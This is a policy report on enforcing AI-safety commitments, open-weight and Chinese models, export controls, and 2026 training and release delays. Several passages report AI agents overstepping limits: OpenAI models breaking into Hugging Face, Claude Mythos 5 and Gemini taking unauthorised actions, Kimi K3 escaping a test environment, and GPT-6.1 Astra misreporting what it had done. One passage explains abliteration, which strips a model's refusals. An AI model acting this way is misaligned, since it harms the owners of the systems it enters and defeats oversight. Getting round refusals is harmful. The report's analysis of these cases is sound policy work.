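The most direct way to enforce voluntary commitments is through section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their choices. It does not need a separate law on AI safety. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the agency can enforce commitments like the accord this way.

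How well the FTC can enforce a voluntary commitment as a deceptive claim depends on how precise the commitment is. Suppose a developer tells customers that an independent auditor is monitoring its models. If it has hired no auditor, the claim is false and the case is fairly simple. If it has shown the auditor only one of its five models, the developer and the FTC can argue about what customers would have understood. If the auditor finds the controls weak, the developer may not have deceived anyone, because it promised only to be audited, not to pass. If it had also called its controls "robust", the FTC would have to prove that they were not, and the word has no agreed meaning.

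A company could also announce that it was leaving the accord. That would not excuse earlier false claims, but the FTC would struggle to enforce a promise the company had openly withdrawn. Even when the FTC wins a case, it usually first gets an order to stop the deception, and the company faces fines only if it breaks that order.

The deception route fits the FTC's current policy. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that under Trump the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do, while still pursuing companies that make false statements about them. But the agency would have to choose to bring the case. After the signing, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC.

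Private parties can also give the promises legal weight. A hospital could write the four layers into its contract with a developer, so that failing to hire an auditor would breach the contract. An insurer could ask about the layers before covering a developer against claims, and might refuse to pay if the developer had answered falsely. Neither can ask for an audit report under the accord until one exists, so contracts and insurance will probably do little to enforce the promises before 2027.

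If a model causes harm, a court may compare the developer's conduct with what its competitors do. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the accord could become an industry standard in this way and so affect companies that never signed. It adds that this would have to happen through the courts, which takes time. American courts normally treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for losses in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs had them. A developer that followed the accord could likewise lose a negligence case if a court found the whole industry's precautions too weak.

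The last route is pressure from officials. The Cato Institute reported that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Developers have reason to take this seriously after Commerce's June order against Anthropic. Michael also wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the FTC. The officials who negotiate the accord's deadlines therefore include people who have punished a signatory or could do so.

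### The FTC investigation and the lawsuits

The FTC was already investigating two of the signatories when they signed. Reports that week confirmed a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan says it concerns controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data and the testing incidents. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

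The investigation began before the accord and concerns earlier conduct, so it does not enforce the accord. But it shows that the FTC can obtain documents and testimony that an auditor might never see. METR's inclusion could also make the third layer harder to carry out, because companies need experienced outside evaluators and few exist.

Ferguson has changed his position on such cases. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that an "unfair" practice must cause substantial injury that people cannot avoid. Under his leadership, the agency later cancelled the Rytr order. In September 2026 he said that a company should not be able to blame a tool for following someone's instructions. That argument is less persuasive for the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's models did something nobody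 had asked for. The FTC's better argument there may be that OpenAI contained its tests badly.

Hacking law has a similar gap. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer intentionally, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have nevertheless brought a class action against OpenAI under California's computer-crime statute. According to Duball, they argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse the company.

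On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are asking the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

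The nonprofits face a difficult case. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law generally has to show that it has lost money or property, and most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened yet. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry's research under a general ban on unfair practices. In the accord, the companies agreed that controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The plaintiffs can use that statement against any company without such controls and audits, but a company that has them can argue that it is acting responsibly.

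### Pressure without rules

Cato likes the accord's flexibility but objects to the government's undefined role in it. Its second article, on Michael's remarks, says this may be "jawboning", in which officials threaten sanctions to obtain an agreement they could not order. The companies know what they have promised, but they do not know which agency will judge them, what counts as a failure, whether the punishment would be a fine or the loss of a product, or whether a favourable audit would protect them. An official could therefore punish a company for its political views and cite safety as the reason. Cato argues that the company could not challenge the government's reasons in court because the government need not publish them.

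Companies have some legal protection against government pressure. Anthropic persuaded a California judge that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its speech, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views the officials dislike. But Anthropic had a formal designation to challenge. A company that changes a model after a worrying phone call from an official has much less evidence to show a judge, and may not want to sue the officials who will review its next model.

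The accord also leaves Congress out of the decision. Nobody voted on it, and smaller developers had no say in a standard that courts may later apply to them. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, called big technology companies' self-regulation "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

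Supporters can reply that the accord came roughly ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, while no bill on frontier safety has reached the president. Signatories can also revise their practices at regular meetings as models change, whereas a statute may be out of date before it takes effect. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the House's earlier principles for AI legislation had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text allows for later laws.

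Speed is a good argument for voluntary commitments as temporary measures, but it is weaker here than it looks. The companies signed quickly, but they took another nine weeks to agree on dates, and the first audits have no deadline. Flexibility also lets the companies weaken their standards as easily as strengthen them, since they write the standards themselves.

The government could be specific about its own part and still move quickly. Without waiting for Congress, the administration could name the agency that judges compliance, list the sanctions it might use and promise to give written reasons for its decisions. Officials could revise those rules as easily as the companies can revise their controls, and a developer could cite the rules in court if officials ignored them.

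## Open-weight and Chinese models

Most oversight of frontier models assumes that developers still control their models after release, but developers of open-weight models give up that control. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to cooperate with American officials.

### Why published weights are hard to oversee

When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, Fable 5 went offline within five hours. Anthropic later blocked the reported jailbreak with a new classifier on its own servers. Neither remedy would work on an open-weight model. The developer could take down its download page, but people could keep using existing copies and run them without the classifier.

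Users can also remove the refusals trained into a model. In one common method, called abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds the pattern that accompanies refusal, and edits the weights so that the model no longer produces it. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this does not make a model more capable. Leaving a dangerous ability out of an open model is therefore more protective than training the model to refuse, although someone else may be able to train the ability back in.

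The developer also cannot watch for misuse, because people who run the weights on their own computers send the developer no data. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Open weights make testing easier, because anyone can download the model, switch off its safeguards and measure what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model broke out of its test environment but did not try to breach other companies' websites. Testers who find a dangerous ability after publication can only warn people about it, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

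### How the rules classify open weights

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from some duties. They need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

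The US framework of August 2026 covers only closed models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule on model weights also exempted open models.

California law classifies a model by its training compute whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and New York and Illinois copied that definition. But some duties in these laws fit open models poorly. For example, a plan for securing unreleased weights no longer matters once the developer publishes them.

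The compute threshold affects Chinese models more than the wording does. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26. On these estimates, the largest Chinese models exceed the EU threshold but reach only about a fifth of the American one, so the three state laws cover no Chinese model yet released, open or closed. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would cover the largest, though a state would have to enforce its law against a company in Beijing or Hangzhou.

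### The dispute of July 2026

Some US officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials considered in 2025:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would have cut off American access to their models without a licence;
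- a security advisory from the NSA and the White House cyber office, to discourage American companies from using the models;
- an executive order under which American companies could host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- Commerce rules based on its powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

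Kimi K3 revived the idea in mid-July because it came close to the best American models and cost less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on foreign companies that steal from American ones, and Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended ordinary distillation and objected only to the large-scale, covert kind.

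The accusation about Fable is uncertain. Moonshot attributed K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denied that they came from distillation. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, pointed out that Fable 5 had not been available for long. Because of the June export order, Moonshot had access to it for about three weeks at most. Fable is therefore unlikely to explain much of K3's ability, but Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models. In September, Anthropic said that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot.

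On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI had signed by 26 July and Google by 27 July. The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

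OpenAI signed the letter even though, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, it and Anthropic had urged restrictions on Chinese rivals on security grounds. The two positions are compatible, since the letter also supports targeted action against unlawful extraction from closed models. Signing it would therefore have done little to hinder OpenAI if it wanted measures against particular Chinese companies.

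Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on the company's website, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that a ban on American companies' use of open models would not stop such a government, which could keep its best model secret, or criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

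Amodei wanted the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that, with biological weapons, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

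Amodei's testing proposal would affect open and closed models differently, though it sounds neutral. If testers found that a closed model could help make a virus, its developer could add filters and release it. An open-weight developer would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private, because users could strip the filters out. A testing rule could therefore prevent the open release of the strongest models without banning open-weight models, which gives some support to critics who suspect Anthropic's motives. The different treatment would still be reasonable if the test found a real danger, because filters would protect the public only for the closed model. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

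The administration had been weighing sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

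### Relief or disadvantage

The August framework came less than two weeks after the letter and left out open models. This helps American open-weight developers in the short term, because they avoid the review and any delay it would cause. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Since Chinese developers would have stayed out, including open models would have burdened mainly the American developers who compete with them.

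The other reading is that customers will come to prefer closed models that have passed a federal review, as some small developers fear. A bank choosing between two similar models might pick the reviewed one because its own regulator would ask fewer questions. An open-weight developer could not remove this disadvantage by volunteering for review, because the framework accepts only closed models.

So far the evidence suggests that going without a review is more a relief than a disadvantage. In July, American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese open models because of their price, although nobody had reviewed those models under the framework. Customers also cannot easily tell which closed models have passed a review, because nobody has to disclose one. The disadvantage would grow if large buyers or insurers began requiring reviews.

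Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a boost that the administration probably did not want. It does give them the same freedom as their American counterparts. The exclusion more clearly weakens safety, because the government reviews models that could be withdrawn after a mistake but not those for which a review before release is the last chance to prevent harm.

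### How far open models lag behind closed ones

How serious that omission is depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated the lag at just over four months. Amodei, who has an interest in stressing the threat, wrote in July that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

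Researchers usually measure such a lag by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The result depends on the tests they choose. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's figure without its method, so the figure is a rough guide. A lag based on public models also understates how far open models trail the strongest closed ones, which developers sometimes withhold, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

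The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 25 times as many operations as the largest Chinese runs. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, Chinese developers are about two years behind in compute. Their models are much closer than that in ability, which suggests that better algorithms, distillation or both have made up most of the difference.

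The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a rule for closed models can keep an ability from becoming widely available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions blocked, on 3 September 2026. If the four-month lag also held for hacking skills, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities and no effective block could appear in January 2027. Defenders would have four months to use the closed model to find and repair flaws, or a year if the lag were that long.

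Delaying a closed model's release for review may also slow open-weight models, because rivals cannot train on a model's answers, a method called distillation, until they can use it. This would matter only to the extent that open-weight developers rely on distillation, and Moonshot denies relying on it for K3.

The lag may grow in 2027. The US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November, and some overseas data centres need permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. Another source said the rule could delay Chinese developer Zhipu's next flagship, which was due in November, until the first quarter of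 2027 or later.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that curbs on distillation would affect smaller updates first, while limits on computing would affect the large training runs behind flagship models. Developers differ in how exposed they are, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

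### China's controls on its own developers

Chinese authorities can require a Chinese developer to test or change a model before publishing it, a power American authorities lack. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures focus on services and their content, including political content. They do not apply to a company that offers no service to the public in mainland China, so they were not designed to control what foreigners do with published weights.

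On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls that apply to the models themselves. The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17 others. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would include AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

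A licence would also be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The parameter test currently matters most. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model meets the compute test, but four exceed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese laboratories are short of chips and often build large models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so compute understates those models' capability. A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a slightly smaller model, so the ranking test is a useful backstop. However, the draft does not name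 a ranking body, and a model could qualify by doing well on a single narrow measure.

In answers that Xinhua (2026) and IT之家 published, the Commerce Ministry explained how the draft would treat different ways of taking a controlled model abroad:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Offers API access, an app or online software | Outside the controls |
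| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model elsewhere abroad | Export that needs a licence |

The ministry's view of API access is nearly the opposite of the one behind Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The ministry considers whether the technology itself leaves China, which it does not think happens when a model answers a prompt.

The treatment of open source is harder to explain as a safety measure. A developer would need an ordinary licence to install a model for one foreign customer but could publish the same weights worldwide under an automatic one. The rule makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology while still allowing the open releases that have attracted so many users to Chinese models. The outright ban on AI for attacking critical systems is more clearly a safety measure, and an automatic licence would presumably not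 help a developer avoid it.

The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The consultation had closed on 15 November. But exporters of the listed technologies have had to register their exports since 16 October under a temporary requirement. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that this requirement covers licensing model weights for use abroad, transferring ownership abroad and passing control of the technology to a foreign company. Registration is for collecting information and is separate from a licence.

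The registration duty has not stopped open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's social-media account, which reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The report came six days after the announcement, so registration can be quick, at least for two leading companies whose success the government wanted to publicise.

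Developers have nevertheless become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft probably contributed, but it is not the only reason. Publishing weights would remain easy under the draft, so Alibaba may have had commercial reasons for withholding them, and Zhipu was already carrying out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for developers to rush out large models before the rules become final, since the draft exempts technology that is already public.

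In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. One of its officials said that China intended to build security measures into development. Such standards could apply to open-weight models before publication, when they would be most useful, if they cover dangerous capabilities as well as content. They could also fill part of the gap in the American framework, although foreign governments would have to rely on Chinese officials to enforce them.

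## Effects on what is built, where, and who gets it

Rules for frontier models could change whether a developer trains a model, whether its own staff use it, where and when it is released, and where the developer puts its people and data centres. In 2026 the leading developers slowed training, internal use and release, mostly without a legal order. The clearest effects of regulation come from rules that forbid something outright, such as the June export order against Anthropic and the American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

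### Delays to training

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It also began to monitor its models more closely, which added about 20% to the computing power it needed, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A company with no spare chips would have to take the extra computing power from other work, so monitoring would use about a sixth of its total (20 units in every 120).

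Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called the pause brief, but reported on 17 November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. Going by those dates, some training may have stopped for up to three months, unless there was more than one pause.

Constantin also reported, on 19 August, that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Unless the two reports concerned different kinds of training, Anthropic had probably already stopped some of it by 19 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*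 (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, having moved the start of pre-training (the first long training run) for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Dario Amodei saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready by January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had built restricted computing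 clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. By those figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China if it pushed back the finished model by the full six weeks. But researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and a better training run may recover some of the time.

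Outsiders cannot check the original November date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the delay. The post also cites the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a company risks legal action over a false statement to investors. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before presenting it publicly as part of its case for a slower pace.

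Anthropic's next base model will arrive later than planned, but the company kept releasing models in 2026, so customers had little reason to notice a delay. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, ten days before its shares began trading.

### Using new models inside the company

Anthropic has also promised that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the same rule as one of five principles for legislation, but with a wait of 60 to 90 days, according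 to The Straits Times.

How much a wait for a new model delays research depends on how much better that model is, because researchers can still use the old one. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Suppose the old model makes research 1.9 times as fast as unaided work, and the new one would make it 2.1 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do 26.6 days' worth of unaided work instead of 29.4, a shortfall they can make up in little more than a day once they have the new model. If the new model were twice as fast as the old one, at 3.8 times unaided speed, the wait would set them back a full week.

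The rule therefore has little effect when models improve gradually and more when they improve suddenly, which is the danger it is meant to address. But it can never delay a model by more than 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that very low risk would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

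Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. The line is hard to draw because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful. Outside evaluators working at the company could check its decisions. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised.

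Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. OpenAI now requires a safety review before employees may use a new model for practical work, and it monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Legal requirements account for little of this, because California's rules on internal use require disclosure but not delay.

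According to Mowshowitz, one visible effect of the Californian law is that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for it alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the regulator and another for its real decisions. A more generous explanation is that a company can be more ambitious in a voluntary policy if the state cannot fine it for falling short. Under either explanation, the law's effect on the company's documents is clearer than its effect on research.

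### Releases that developers limited or cancelled

When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, it gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes the company's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. On 13 October it opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The restriction had lasted 13 days, the same length as the one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer.

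OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it said that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The cancellation delayed customers' upgrade until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, but they still had a leading model in GPT-6 Astra, which had been available since 3 September.

These decisions came amid frequent reports of incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The limited release of Argon came 12 days after the disclosure.

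### How far regulation explains the slower pace

No American law required any of these delays. The White House accord of 29 September covers training but sets no pause. Earlier that month, Trump had rejected a general slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Regulation is a more plausible influence on Google's release. The June executive order encourages developers to give models to trusted partners before releasing them publicly, and Google was taking part in the government's voluntary review. But Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, before the order, so developers had their own reasons to release models in stages.

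Fear of regulators is harder to rule out. By the autumn the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Commerce had shown that it could take a model off the market within hours. A careful company might slow down to avoid similar action. But fear of lawsuits or of losing customers would have the same effect, and a company's statement that it acted out of concern for safety does not show which of these fears was the reason.

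The details of the changes suggest that OpenAI made them out of concern for safety and security. After its agents reached the internet from a test environment, OpenAI cut off internet access for the models in training. It also continues to have teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new system. A company that wanted only to placate officials could have chosen something cheaper and easier to advertise. With GPT-6.1, though, concern for safety and concern for ordinary product quality lead to the same choices, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

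Anthropic's delay also has commercial explanations. Stolen weights would harm the company as well as the public, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. In his essay, Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. However, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company told investors safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, and that Amodei described "costly delays" to launches. Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement, but index funds were also due to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors thought the delay would do the company no financial harm.

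Competition explains much of why developers did not slow down earlier or further. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities outran its safety work. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). By the autumn OpenAI had paused too, so pausing put Anthropic at less of a competitive disadvantage, and the incidents had made the danger harder to deny. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that the pace of progress since the summer was one of two things that had convinced him to slow down.

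OpenAI made a similar complaint in a 30 November post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They wrote that pausing training had put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They want shared standards so that careful companies do not lose ground. If they are right, a binding rule would affect the pace of development most by letting developers slow down together, which each is now reluctant to do alone. The companies' conduct in 2026 is consistent with this, although a company that wants to look reluctant to race would make the same argument.

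### Delayed products in Europe

Laws other than the AI Act caused two well-known delays in Europe in 2024. In June Apple said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to EU users that year. In July Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

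Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology platforms open parts of their systems to rivals. The release dates support that account. Apple released the features on Macs in the EU in October 2024, when American iPhone users first received them, but EU iPhone users waited until the spring of 2025. The AI Act treats the two devices alike, whereas Apple's duties under the Digital Markets Act covered the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's. Translation may also account for part of the gap of about five months, since the EU iPhone release added French, German and other languages.

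Meta's difficulty was privacy law. In June 2024 the Irish data-protection regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still planned to release its new models in the UK, whose data-protection law is nearly identical, because it expected clearer answers from British officials. This suggests that Meta was deterred more by uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law than by the law's text. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025 with fewer features, and the licence for its Llama 4 models that April still did not allow companies based there to use the multimodal versions.

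OpenAI's 2025 releases also suggest that the AI Act was not the main cause of delays in Europe. Its video generator, Sora, reached the EU, the UK and Switzerland in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. In July the company launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, everywhere it operated except the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where users waited a few weeks longer. Neither the UK nor Switzerland is subject to the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and five days later OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day.

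A list of delayed products exaggerates the problem because companies do not announce that a product reached Europe on time. Companies lobbying against a law also have a reason to blame it for delays. The examples show that European law, particularly privacy and competition rules, can delay AI products by weeks or months, but they do not establish the average delay.

The most abrupt restriction on Europeans' access to a frontier model in 2026 was the US government's June order, which cut them off from a model that Anthropic had already released in Europe. The EU's AI Office is not known to have withdrawn or delayed a model.

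### Threats to leave and decisions to stay

During the debate over California's SB 1047 in August 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author replied that moving would not help, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. SB 53, the lighter law that replaced it, took effect in January 2026, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has moved its headquarters from San Francisco. This is fair evidence that SB 53 did not drive them out, though only weak evidence of what they would have done under the stricter SB 1047.

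Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas. He called a California law on schools and gender identity the last straw, and a month later he supported SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. The moves were therefore not a response to AI regulation.

The European threat was shorter-lived. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Brussels and announced one in Munich, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich. A company can escape the AI Act only by giving up its European customers, so moving staff elsewhere would have gained OpenAI almost nothing.

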